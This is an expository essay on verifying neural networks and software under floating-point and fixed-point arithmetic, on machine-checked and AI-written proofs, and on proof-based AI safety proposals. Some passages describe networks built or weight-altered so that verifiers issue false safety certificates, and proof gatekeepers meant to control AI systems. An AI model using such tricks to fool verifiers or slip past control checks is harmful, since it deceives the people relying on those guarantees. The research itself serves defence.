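It has only "for all" quantifiers and is true over both the reals and the integers, but it is false in single precision, as the earlier example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ shows. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits, so just above 2²⁴ it can store only every second integer. The number 2²⁴ + 1 lies halfway between two storable numbers, and the usual rule rounds it to 2²⁴, so the result is 0 instead of 1. Double precision keeps 53 digits and fails in the same way at x = 2⁵³.

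The order of operations also affects the machine's result. If the machine first computes 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ and then adds 1, it gets 1 in either format. Over the reals, both orders give the same result, so a proof over the reals does not account for the order the machine uses.

A program often doesn't specify this order. A unit in a neural network may add hundreds of products, and software libraries group the additions to suit the hardware. There are more than 34 million ways to add ten numbers, and rounding may give them different results. According to Szász and colleagues, the order depends on the processor, the library and even the number of inputs processed at once. It can also change from run to run when the processor computes parts of a sum in parallel. The same input can then have several possible outputs, and a safety proof has to cover all of them.

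### False verdicts about deployed networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, credits Jia and Rinard with first showing that a complete verifier's verdict can be false because of rounding in the network. They searched for inputs that lie almost exactly at the permitted distance from the point where the label changes. Suppose a verifier correctly proves that a network computed in exact arithmetic gives the same label to every image within distance 0.1 of a photo, but the label changes just beyond that distance. A tiny rounding error can then change the label of an image within that distance.

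Such cases occur only at the very edge of a region, but Szász and colleagues found much larger failures in networks they had built to behave differently on different machines. One network classified 98.11% of test images of handwritten digits correctly with 64-bit numbers, but only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another network's accuracy rose from 0.11% to 98.11% on the same graphics processor when it handled ten images at a time instead of one.

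They ran eight verifiers in ten configurations on 100 images. A verifier that covered all possible machines would have certified none of these images.

| What changes the network's behaviour | Configurations that certified images wrongly |
|---|---|
| number format | 10 of 10 |
| order of additions, easiest case | 0 of 10 |
| order of additions, harder case | 6 of 10 |
| order of additions, hardest case | 10 of 10 |

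The failures in the first row occurred because the network ran in a different format from the one the verifier used. In the hardest case, none of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the bad behaviour, although a machine could use an order of operations that does. They argue that a verifier should still detect it, because it is very hard to determine exactly which orders a complex machine may use.

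These networks show what a malicious supplier could hide from a verifier, but not how often ordinary networks have the problem. Murray tested three ordinary image classifiers with a certifier that computes with exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors of its own. For permitted changes between about 4·10⁻⁸ and 2·10⁻⁶, a search easily found 30 false certificates per network. For changes of a realistic size, it found none among the test images. The search could have missed some, but these networks' rounding errors are tiny and the certifier approves most images with room to spare.

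The result was different when Murray assumed an attacker who could alter the weights. The alteration lowered the digit classifier's accuracy only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual distance. At least 24 of these certificates were false. For the other two classifiers, at least 204 and 370 were false, or 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates issued. The certifier could not detect the alteration because it barely affects the network in exact arithmetic.

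### Following the machine's own order

One fix is to verify the calculation exactly as the machine performs it. Many verifiers compute their bounds with interval arithmetic, which rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up. These bounds always contain the exact real-number result, but they may not contain the result the machine computes.

For example, suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1000, 4, 4 and 2. The exact sum is 1010. If the machine starts with 1000, it rounds 1004 back to 1000, rounds the next two sums to 1000 as well, and ends with 1000. A verifier that starts with the small numbers computes 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 and then 1010, without rounding. Its lower and upper bounds are both 1010, so it would wrongly confirm that the machine's result is at least 1005.

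If the verifier follows the machine's order, its bounds after each addition are

- 1000 and 1010 after adding the first 4;
- 1000 and 1020 after adding the second 4;
- 1000 and 1030 after adding 2.

These bounds contain the machine's result, and the verifier no longer confirms the false property.

Szász and colleagues proved that both parts of this example hold in general. Interval bounds are safe if the machine always uses one known order and the verifier uses the same order and number format. If the machine may use any order, then under any rounding rule, some choices of input and verifier order give bounds that exclude a possible result. More advanced methods, such as those that enclose each unit between lines, have the same weakness because they reduce to interval arithmetic for a plain sum.

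If the order of the additions is unknown, a verifier could still get a safe lower bound by using the order that gives the smallest possible result, but that order is hard to find. Adding the numbers from largest to smallest, by value or by absolute value, does not always produce it. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard, as a very similar problem is known to be.

The repair therefore works only for a machine whose order of operations, number format and rounding rule are fixed and fully known, and modelling all of these takes a lot of computation. Some tools translate a network into a C program and give it to an ordinary program verifier that models machine numbers. Murray reports that the networks in a benchmark for this approach have at most 170,000 parameters, and that the verifiers solve few of its cases.

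Fixed-point formats make the problem easier. Adding two fixed-point numbers of the same format is integer addition, so the order of additions does not matter unless a result overflows. The remaining rounding errors have a known bound, which is why Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a possible way to get sound proofs about deployed networks.

### Proving a larger margin

The other repair still uses a proof over the reals, but the proof must establish a stronger property. The *margin* of a classifier is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The classifier gives the correct label as long as the margin is positive.

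Suppose a verifier proves that the exact network's margin is at least 0.01 for every input in a region. If rounding can change the margin by at most 0.002, the deployed network's margin is at least 0.008, so the property holds for it too. If rounding could change the margin by up to 0.02, the deployed margin might be as low as −0.01, so we can't tell whether the property holds.

The error limit has to hold for every input in the region, so measuring the error on some inputs is not enough. The limit must also hold for every order in which the machine may do the additions.

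### Certificates for floating-point execution

Murray's method computes such limits and uses them to certify robustness. It starts from a quick test for exact networks that uses a *Lipschitz constant*, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the margin by at most L·r. If the margin at an input x is greater than L·ε, it stays positive for every input within distance ε of x.

A network computed with rounding has no useful Lipschitz constant, because its output can jump by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are. The method therefore takes a detour through the exact network:

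- The machine computes a margin at x. Subtracting an error limit E₁ gives a lower bound on the exact margin at x.
- Subtracting L·ε gives a lower bound on the exact margin at any x′ within distance ε.
- Subtracting another error limit, E₂, gives a lower bound on the margin that the machine would compute at x′.

The method issues a certificate if

computed margin − E₁ − L·ε − E₂ > 0.

For example, suppose the computed margin is 0.5, L is 1.2 and ε is 0.3. Then L·ε is 0.36, which leaves 0.14 for rounding errors. The input gets a certificate if E₁ is 0.02 and E₂ is 0.03, but not if both are 0.1.

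To find the error limits, the method goes through the network layer by layer. If D is the limit on the error entering a layer, the limit on the error leaving it is

α·D + β.

Here α is the most the layer can magnify an incoming error, and β covers the layer's own rounding errors. The error starts at 0 because the machine can store the input exactly.

In single precision, each operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, as long as its result is neither too large nor too close to 0. For a sum of n products, the total error is at most (1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1, relative to the sum of the products' absolute values. For 1,000 products this is about 0.006%. The bound holds for any order of additions, so unlike interval bounds it does not require knowing which order the machine uses. In half precision, where each operation has a relative error of up to 2⁻¹¹, the same formula gives 63% for 1,000 products,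 and the method certified nothing in that format.

The certificates are guaranteed to hold only if the machine rounds every operation individually to the nearest storable number and the activation function adds no rounding errors. ReLU meets the second condition, but smooth functions such as the hyperbolic tangent do not. The method itself checks that no result can overflow. The theory does not cover fused operations or accelerators that round differently.

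Murray tested the method on six networks in single precision. The table gives the percentage of test inputs that each network classified correctly and that also received a certificate.

| Network | Exact arithmetic | Single precision | Single precision with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 |
| Fashion MNIST, clothes | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 |
| CIFAR-10, colour photos | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 |
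| HIGGS, particle physics | 62.69 | 59.13 | 61.97 |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 |

For the last column, the certifier also ran the network in double precision, where rounding errors are far smaller. Comparing the two runs shows how much error single precision caused at x, which is often much less than the worst case. The certifier also used the double-precision run to better estimate the size of the values inside the network.

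Without measurements, CIFAR-10 lost more than half of its certificates because its inputs are large relative to the permitted change. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, whereas L·ε grows with the permitted change. The input is about 207 times as large as the permitted change for CIFAR-10, and 35 times as large for the 62 characters. On average, the allowance for rounding was therefore slightly larger than L·ε for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of L·ε for the characters. Network size does not explain the difference, since both networks have the same architecture.

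How a method accounts for rounding also matters. GPUPoly, an established verifier that encloses units between lines, adds an error term for every product in its analysis, and these terms accumulate. It kept 99.6% of its exact-arithmetic result on MNIST, but between 1.3% and 70% on the other four image networks. Murray's method kept at least 98.3% on four of the five and 76.6% on CIFAR-10. The comparison favoured GPUPoly, which had to cover smaller regions and ignored some of the rounding. Murray's certifier took 2 to 16 milliseconds per input on a laptop, after up to a minute and a half of preparation per image network. In double precision, neither tool lost any certificates by accounting for rounding.

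The new certifier issued no certificates for the altered networks at the usual distances. This is sound but not very informative, because most of the withheld certificates may have been true.

### Limits on quantisation error

Rounding to 6 or 8 bits causes much larger errors than single precision. Debbas and colleagues compute bounds on the difference between an exact network and its quantised version, which can likewise be subtracted from a proven margin. On the ACAS Xu networks, however, these bounds are tight only for small input regions. When each input could change by 3/256, the bounds were on average 1.4 apart. This average rose to 111.9 at 13/256 and 705.6 at 26/256.

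Most of this growth probably comes from the analysis rather than the quantised networks. With changes of up to 19/256, the width was almost the same for 6, 8 and 10 bits, although the 10-bit format rounds 16 times as finely as the 6-bit one. The method bounds each network's outputs separately and then subtracts the bounds. If one network's outputs lie between 2 and 5 and the other's between 1.9 and 5.2, the subtraction allows differences of up to 3.2, even if the two never differ by more than 0.2 on the same input. Debbas and colleagues gave both analyses a shared description of the input, but this made almost no difference on average, so the relaxations inside the networks seem to be the main cause.

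### Stating the number type of a query

A user also needs to know whether a "safe" verdict refers to the network computed with real numbers or with machine numbers. Many verifiers read queries in a shared language, VNN-LIB, which the competition VNN-COMP also uses. A query lists constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, and a separate file contains the network, usually in ONNX format. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB had no way to state which kind of numbers a query meant.

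Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define a new version in which the author of a query must declare a number type for every input and output. For a network with five inputs, the line

`(declare-input X float32 [1,5])`

means that the query is about 32-bit machine numbers. The author can instead write

`(declare-input X real [1,5])`

which permits the verifier to treat the network as a function over the reals. By choosing this type, the author accepts that the verdict may be false for the deployed network. A query that uses the type "real" must use it throughout.

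The language also rejects comparisons between different types, even between 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, where a conversion would be exact. This prevents a query from changing number systems halfway through without anyone noticing.

Verifiers that work over the reals may give unsound verdicts for the deployed network, but Roy and colleagues considered it equally undesirable to exclude them, because that would rule out many existing tools. The declared type lets these tools remain in use while others develop verifiers for machine numbers.

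Declaring 32-bit numbers does not fully specify what a network computes, however, because VNN-LIB takes the meaning of a network from ONNX, which has no formal definition of its operations. A working group began writing one for part of ONNX in 2024 but had not announced a release date by 2026. VNN-LIB 2.0 also assumes that such a definition will assign a single mathematical function to each network, which does not fit a machine whose output can vary with the order of additions.

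### Safe actions for a controller

A controller adds a further difficulty because each action affects the situation in which it must act next, so an error that is harmless in one step might cause an accident after a thousand. Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025), in *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, handle this case, from the proof over the reals to a circuit that uses fixed-point numbers.

One of their examples is a robot that drives towards a wall. Let p be its distance from the wall in metres and v its speed towards the wall. The controller chooses a new speed at least once a second, and the top speed is 10 metres per second. A *control envelope* is a rule that says which actions are safe in each state. Here it allows any speed with

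0 ≤ v ≤ 10 and v ≤ p.

The condition p ≥ 0 is an inductive invariant. If it holds when the controller chooses v, the robot travels at most v ≤ p metres before the next choice, so it cannot pass the wall. The robot therefore stays safe indefinitely, whichever allowed speeds the controller chooses. Teuber and colleagues write such proofs in *differential dynamic logic*, which can describe both program steps and continuous motion. Real numbers represent the robot's position directly, because distance and time are continuous.

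An earlier method, VerSAILLE, uses this proof to verify a neural network. If the network computes the speed f(p), it is enough to prove that

for all p ≥ 0: 0 ≤ f(p) ≤ 10 and f(p) ≤ p.

This query concerns a single decision, so an ordinary network verifier can answer it, yet the answer covers an unlimited number of decisions. In the example, a simple formula takes the place of the network:

f(p) = 10 − 100/(p + 10).

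It satisfies the condition f(p) ≤ p because p − f(p) equals p²/(p + 10), which is never negative.

### An envelope that survives errors

At the wall, p and f(p) are both 0, so the robot stops. If rounding turns f(p) into 0.000001, the robot hits the wall. Stopping earlier does not help, because the robot cannot reverse, and if every decision adds a tiny forward speed, it eventually uses up any remaining distance. No controller that stays within this envelope can be safe against such errors, however accurately it computes.

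Teuber and colleagues therefore test the envelope before they test the network. They treat rounding, inaccurate sensors and inaccurate motors as disturbances of limited size, and describe the situation as a game. One player, Demon, chooses the actions and tries to keep the system safe, and the other, Angel, chooses the disturbances. An envelope is *robust* if Demon can always win. To prove this, they check a condition of the form

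for every state and every sensor error, there is an allowed action such that, for every error in carrying it out, the resulting action is still allowed.

If the formula's conditions are polynomial, Tarski's algorithm can check it despite the alternation between "for all" and "there is", because the states, actions and errors are all real quantities.

Letting the robot reverse solves the problem. If the speed can be wrong by up to δ, the controller must choose v so that v + δ ≤ p. It can always do this, since v = −δ is safe even at the wall. The paper proves that the new envelope is robust for δ up to half the top speed. If there is a second wall behind the robot, the corridor must also be long enough for the robot to reverse without hitting that wall.

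The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because it quantifies over all states that satisfy the invariant, and some of these may never occur. If the condition fails, the counterexample may therefore be spurious, and a stronger invariant might still prove the envelope robust.

### From the envelope to the circuit

The next step is to check the controller with errors included. Suppose that the distance sensor can be wrong by up to 0.25 metres and the computed speed by up to 0.25 metres per second. With one wall, the main condition becomes

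for all p ≥ 0 and all a and e from −0.25 to 0.25: f(p + a) + e ≤ p.

This formula again has only "for all" quantifiers, because the controller determines the action. The original controller fails because it leaves no room for error at the wall. Replacing the 10 at the start of the controller's formula with 9.5 lowers every speed by half a metre per second, which is just enough to fix this. In the worst case at the wall, the sensor reports 0.25 metres, the controller computes a speed of about −0.256, and the error raises it to about −0.006, so the robot still moves away from the wall.

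Since e can be any real number in its range, it covers any rounding error the machine makes within that range. The proof therefore relaxes the machine's arithmetic rather than replacing it with exact arithmetic.

Engineers can also use the limit to determine how much accuracy they need. Daisy, a tool that chooses fixed-point formats and computes a guaranteed bound on their error, first produced a 32-bit version of the controller. Its error was at most 5.37·10⁻⁶, far below the permitted 0.25, and the circuit needed 68 clock cycles per decision. Daisy then found a version that uses at most 17 bits, still meets the limit, and needs only 30 cycles.

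### Cars and aircraft

Teuber and colleagues applied the method to four neural networks. Two control a car that follows another, and two advise pilots on how to prevent collisions. The car networks have 256 ReLU units each, and one has more than 12,000 parameters. The aircraft networks have 270 units each.

| Network | Verification, exact | Verification, with errors | Choosing the formats | Clock cycles |
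|---|---|---|---|---|
| car, any acceleration | 2.02 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 1.53 hours | 567 |
| car, three actions | 59 seconds | 1 minute | 2.01 hours | 579 |
| aircraft, current advice "do not climb" | 18.92 minutes | 27.45 minutes | 1.73 hours | 655 |
| aircraft, current advice "do not descend" | 15.75 minutes | 19.1 minutes | 1.82 hours | 656 |

For the car that can choose any acceleration, the envelope from earlier work was not robust. It allowed situations in which the car could avoid a crash only by braking at exactly its maximum rate, so a slightly weaker braking command, which rounding could produce, would not be enough. Teuber and colleagues changed the envelope, proved the new one safe and robust, and then verified the network for errors of up to 1.0 in the acceleration.

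The other car network chooses whether to brake, keep its speed or accelerate by computing a score for each action. The margin method cannot cover every situation, because somewhere between the states where the network brakes and those where it does not, two scores are equal, and even the smallest error can change the decision. But a changed decision is dangerous only if the new action is unsafe. The proof therefore has to show that wherever an error of up to 0.01 could change the choice, the envelope also allows the other action. The trained network met this condition.

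The same reasoning applies to the two aircraft networks, which also choose from a list of actions. Earlier work proved these two networks safe in exact arithmetic but found that the complete set, which has one network for each current piece of advice, was unsafe. The new proofs extend the guarantee for the two networks to fixed-point arithmetic, but the complete system remains unsafe.

Choosing a separate format for each variable helped these four networks much less than it helped the robot. It used 2.14% to 6.18% fewer bits than a single format, and the number of clock cycles hardly changed. With a single format, the aircraft networks needed 42 bits to stay within their error limits, while 32 were enough for the car networks.

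The guarantee still depends on the tools that produced it. Teuber and colleagues used a network verifier that relies on nnenum for linear queries. Murray lists nnenum among the tools that assume real arithmetic in their own calculations as well as in the network. The permitted disturbances cover rounding in the controller but not in the verifier, which could therefore report an unsafe controller as safe.

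## Machine-checked proofs where no solver decides

No algorithm can decide every question about programs that multiply integers, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. In *interactive theorem proving*, a person or an AI system writes the proof, and a small program called the *kernel* checks that each step follows from earlier ones by one of a few fixed rules. The best-known systems of this kind are Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Coq.

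### A proof by induction

Take a loop that multiplies two variables. It starts with a = 3 and p = 1 and repeats these assignments forever:

set p to p·a, then set a to a + 2.

The values of p are 1, 3, 15, 105 and so on, and we want to prove that p is never even. A suitable inductive invariant is "there are integers k and m with a = 2k + 1 and p = 2m + 1":

- At the start, k is 1 and m is 0.
- A step changes p to (2m + 1)(2k + 1), which equals 2(2km + k + m) + 1, and changes a to 2(k + 1) + 1. Both have the required form again.

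By induction, the invariant is therefore true after any number of steps, so p is never even.

A solver for the reals would not help here, because every real number is 2m + 1 for some real m. The proof works for integers because its author supplies the integer 2km + k + m, and the kernel only has to confirm that both sides are equal when multiplied out. Authors rarely write such routine algebra themselves. They call a *tactic*, a program that generates the small steps, and the kernel checks those steps too, much as a checker checks a solver's certificate. An error in a tactic can make a proof fail, but it cannot make the kernel accept an invalid one.

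The property also holds on a 64-bit machine, where p soon overflows and wraps around. Wrapping subtracts a multiple of 2⁶⁴, which is even, so p stays odd.

Users of such a proof still have to trust the kernel and understand the theorem. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the AI model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* puts its length at roughly 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. The organisation that develops Lean ran the checker on the proof and declared "full confidence" in it. Programmers have written versions of Lean's kernel in several languages, so an error in one is unlikely to be in the others. People still have to confirm that the theorem states the Riemann Hypothesis, but they can do this without reading the proof.

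### What undecidability leaves open

Because safety is undecidable, no single method can decide it for all programs. Whichever axioms we choose, Gödel's theorem also implies that some safe programs can't be proved safe from them. But developers don't need to verify every possible program. They can write a program and its proof together, and change the program if they can't complete the proof.

In *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026), AI agents had to write parts of software repositories in Lean and prove them correct. In five cases, an agent replaced a complicated algorithm with a simpler one of its own and proved all 250 required properties. When the agents had to use the original algorithms, they proved only 201. The simpler programs were correct but less efficient.

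### The seL4 microkernel

An operating-system kernel controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a correctness proof, written in Isabelle/HOL, for one such kernel, seL4. *PROMISE* (2026) describes it as the first machine-checked proof that a complete general-purpose operating-system kernel meets its specification. The proof covers the entire C implementation and, according to *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), rules out crashes and undefined behaviour.

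The proof connects several descriptions of seL4. The most abstract one specifies what each operation should do, and the C code specifies how. Every step of the C code corresponds to something the abstract description allows, so if the abstract description can never reach a bad state, neither can the C code. A proof about a sound relaxation covers the original program for the same reason. The seL4 proof models C integers as fixed-width machine words, so it needs no real-valued proxy.

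The 2009 version of seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C. Its proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, almost half of which went into reusable tools and methods. Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, about 600 lines of assembly code, the boot code, cache management, and the hardware were correct. Later proofs added security properties, such as access control. For some processors, they also show that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

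In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme, Ammann reports that seL4 also withstood testers' sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

### Programs and proofs written by AI

Most software developers cannot spend 20 person-years on a proof, so researchers have begun to let AI systems write proofs. The kernel rejects incorrect steps, so the AI system does not have to be reliable. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a typical arrangement in which an AI agent writes a proof and the Coq kernel either accepts it or reports the step that failed. The agent can revise the proof up to 30 times. The tool also rejects proofs that contain "Admitted", a command that makes Coq accept a theorem without proof.

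*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested nine AI models on tasks that give the model a formal specification and require it to write both the program and the proof. The tasks are in Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny and Verus pass the proof to an SMT solver, so the model adds only invariants and hints, whereas in Lean the model writes a proof for the kernel to check. For most tasks, each model had five attempts.

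| Language | Solved by the best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 31% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 18% (GPT-5) | 27% |

Bursuc and colleagues think that Verus was harder than Dafny partly because of its integers. Dafny's integers have no size limit, while Verus checks Rust programs, which use machine integers, so a proof must also show that nothing overflows. On an older set of Dafny tasks, where only the proof was missing, the best result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

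Most of these tasks require a single function. The 43 repositories that Ye and colleagues used have about 63 required properties each, and a repository counts as solved only if the agent proves all of them. With 90 minutes for each repository, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting solved 27, and Claude Opus 4.8 solved 8. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the individual properties, but the remaining ones often depended on the same few invariants, which it never found. In other runs, agents proved 83.9% of the properties that needed no auxiliary theorem, but only 50.6% of those that needed a chain of four or more.

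Agents have also written long proofs for practical software, with detailed instructions from experts. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes about 125,000 lines of proof that agents wrote for cryptographic code. That is more than half the length of the original seL4 proof, although AI-written proofs tend to be wordier. The project also compared three models on seven hard proofs, each of which would probably have taken a person hours. Only Claude Opus 5 completed each of them in a single session, and it was about 2.8 times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8.

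### Proofs of the wrong statement

A proof checker cannot tell whether a specification says what its author meant. Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Proof*, give a specification for repairing a fault in the plotting library Matplotlib, which cut off parts of some graphs. The program has to compute a frame for a list of points, and the specification has two main conditions:

- every point lies inside the frame or on its edge;
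- each side of the frame touches at least one point.

If the author had forgotten the second condition, a program could draw an enormous frame around every graph and still have a valid proof. (The specification uses exact fractions where Matplotlib uses machine numbers. This is harmless here because the program only compares coordinates, and comparing two ordinary machine numbers involves no rounding.)

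In an example from *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026), a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result is at least 0. Returning 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 satisfies the specification.

Sometimes a program passes verification without stating any condition on its result. Vempaty and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which a language model writes programs in Dafny. On a common set of exercises, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones stated nothing about their result, so Dafny had checked only more basic properties, such as that the program stops. Just 1.9% referred to a separately written specification. The others weren't necessarily all meaningless, because this figure comes from a simple search for names and a program can also state a useful condition directly.

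Their own system requires such a reference, yet 11% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% did on another. Weak specifications could be the cause, but so could errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions by hand and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

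Ma and colleagues measured how much a good specification helps. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 reports of 500 real faults in Python projects, and its repairs passed the hidden tests in 85.0% of cases. AI auditors then searched for inputs on which a repair behaved differently from the official one. The repair also passed this check in only 58.2% of the 500 cases, so almost a third of the repairs that had passed the tests were probably wrong.

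When the model also received a correct formal specification, 94.0% to 96.2% of its repairs passed the tests, depending on the verifier. Part of this gain came from learning where the fault was, which on its own raised the rate to 88.2%. When the model had to write its own specification, the rate was 83.8% to 85.6%, about the same as without one. In a separate test, only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit. Most of those that failed covered only some of the functions that had to change. The auditors were language models, so the audit figures are estimates.

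### Proposals to base AI safety on proofs

If a simple program can check a proof, we don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. The Decoder's *In their quest for AGI safety, researchers are turning to mathematical proof* summarises a 2023 safety proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro based on this idea. Before an AI system could act, it would have to prove that the action complies with a formal specification, and secure hardware would check the proof. Other secure hardware would control who may change the rules.

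Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of a terrorist group that wants to use AI to make and spread a virus. None of the DNA synthesis machines, the drones meant to release the virus, or the chips running the AI would run without a safety check. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that such guarantees would bind even a superintelligent AI, because no AI, however intelligent, can produce a valid proof of a false statement.

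*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes a more general framework with three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* provides a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the example of the robot that must not hit a wall, the world model consists of the equations for distance and speed, and the safety specification is p ≥ 0.

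The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a programme based on these ideas, initially led by Dalrymple. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in critical industries. ARIA hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a verified "gatekeeper". It announced a change of course in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), though it still believed in the overall vision.

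Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives two reasons in the May 2026 plan. AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools that AI agents can use to write and check proofs. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely in the time available, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It still hopes to extend proofs to physical systems such as power grids and medical devices. A specification for these could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

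### The objection from incomplete models

Critics object that a proof about a model doesn't cover what the model leaves out. In the car park example, we proved that x never exceeds 10, but x changes only when the barrier lifts. If a motorcycle squeezes past the barrier when the car park is full, there are 11 vehicles inside, although the theorem is still true.

Listing everything that matters is much harder for an AI system that acts in the world. Suppose we want to prove that a program never damages other computers. Even if it sends only ordinary requests, some sequence of them might trigger an unknown fault in a database server. The proof would need an accurate description of every server the program could reach. To prove that a piece of synthetic DNA is harmless, we would need a similar description of human biology, which nobody has. We would also have to define harm. Metz points out in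 *Cyber Defence* that even for ordinary software, someone must first write the specification, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong in use.

Some proponents reply that they want to prove only that particular infrastructure resists a stated class of attacks, for example that a chip never reveals its cryptographic keys. They do not claim to prove that something as complex as a human brain would always act safely. This narrower goal is more realistic, but an AI system could still cause harm by means that the protected infrastructure does not control. Proponents acknowledge that hidden AI systems would be a serious danger, especially before verified hardware is widespread.

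Another reply is that the known laws of physics cover everything in ordinary experience, and that engineers already have formal models of fluids, materials and circuits. Critics answer that engineers fit these models to measurements rather than deriving them from the basic laws, make different simplifications for each application, and add safety margins for whatever they have left out. Even if the laws are complete, no computer can use them to calculate what a new virus would do in a human body.

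Ammann's plan calls for models that can express both probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. A monitor would compare the model with observations while the system runs, and the system could also have a backup controller. This can help if sensors reveal an error in time, but not if the damage appears only weeks later.

### Which disagreements concern proof

Some of these disagreements are about whether AI systems can find the proofs. The results on cryptographic code suggest that they can write long ones, but the unsolved repositories in Vero show that large programs with many connected properties remain difficult. Proofs about large neural networks are further away, since even the largest network in the 2026 verification competition was far smaller than current language models. Proponents can partly avoid this problem by asking an AI system for a program or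 design that comes with a proof, because the proof doesn't have to cover the network that produced it.

The disagreements about DNA, physics and harm concern modelling. A better prover cannot establish whether a DNA sequence is dangerous or whether a manufactured chip matches its design, because the proof has to assume the answer. Experiments and inspections can provide evidence. What counts as harm depends partly on values, and Ammann's list of open problems includes how to involve the people affected in choosing acceptable risks. She also expects that people will need to review specifications and assumptions more carefully as AI systems write more of the proofs.

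Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal also depends on whether laboratories, chip makers and governments would adopt the required checks, which is a political question that better proofs or models would not settle.
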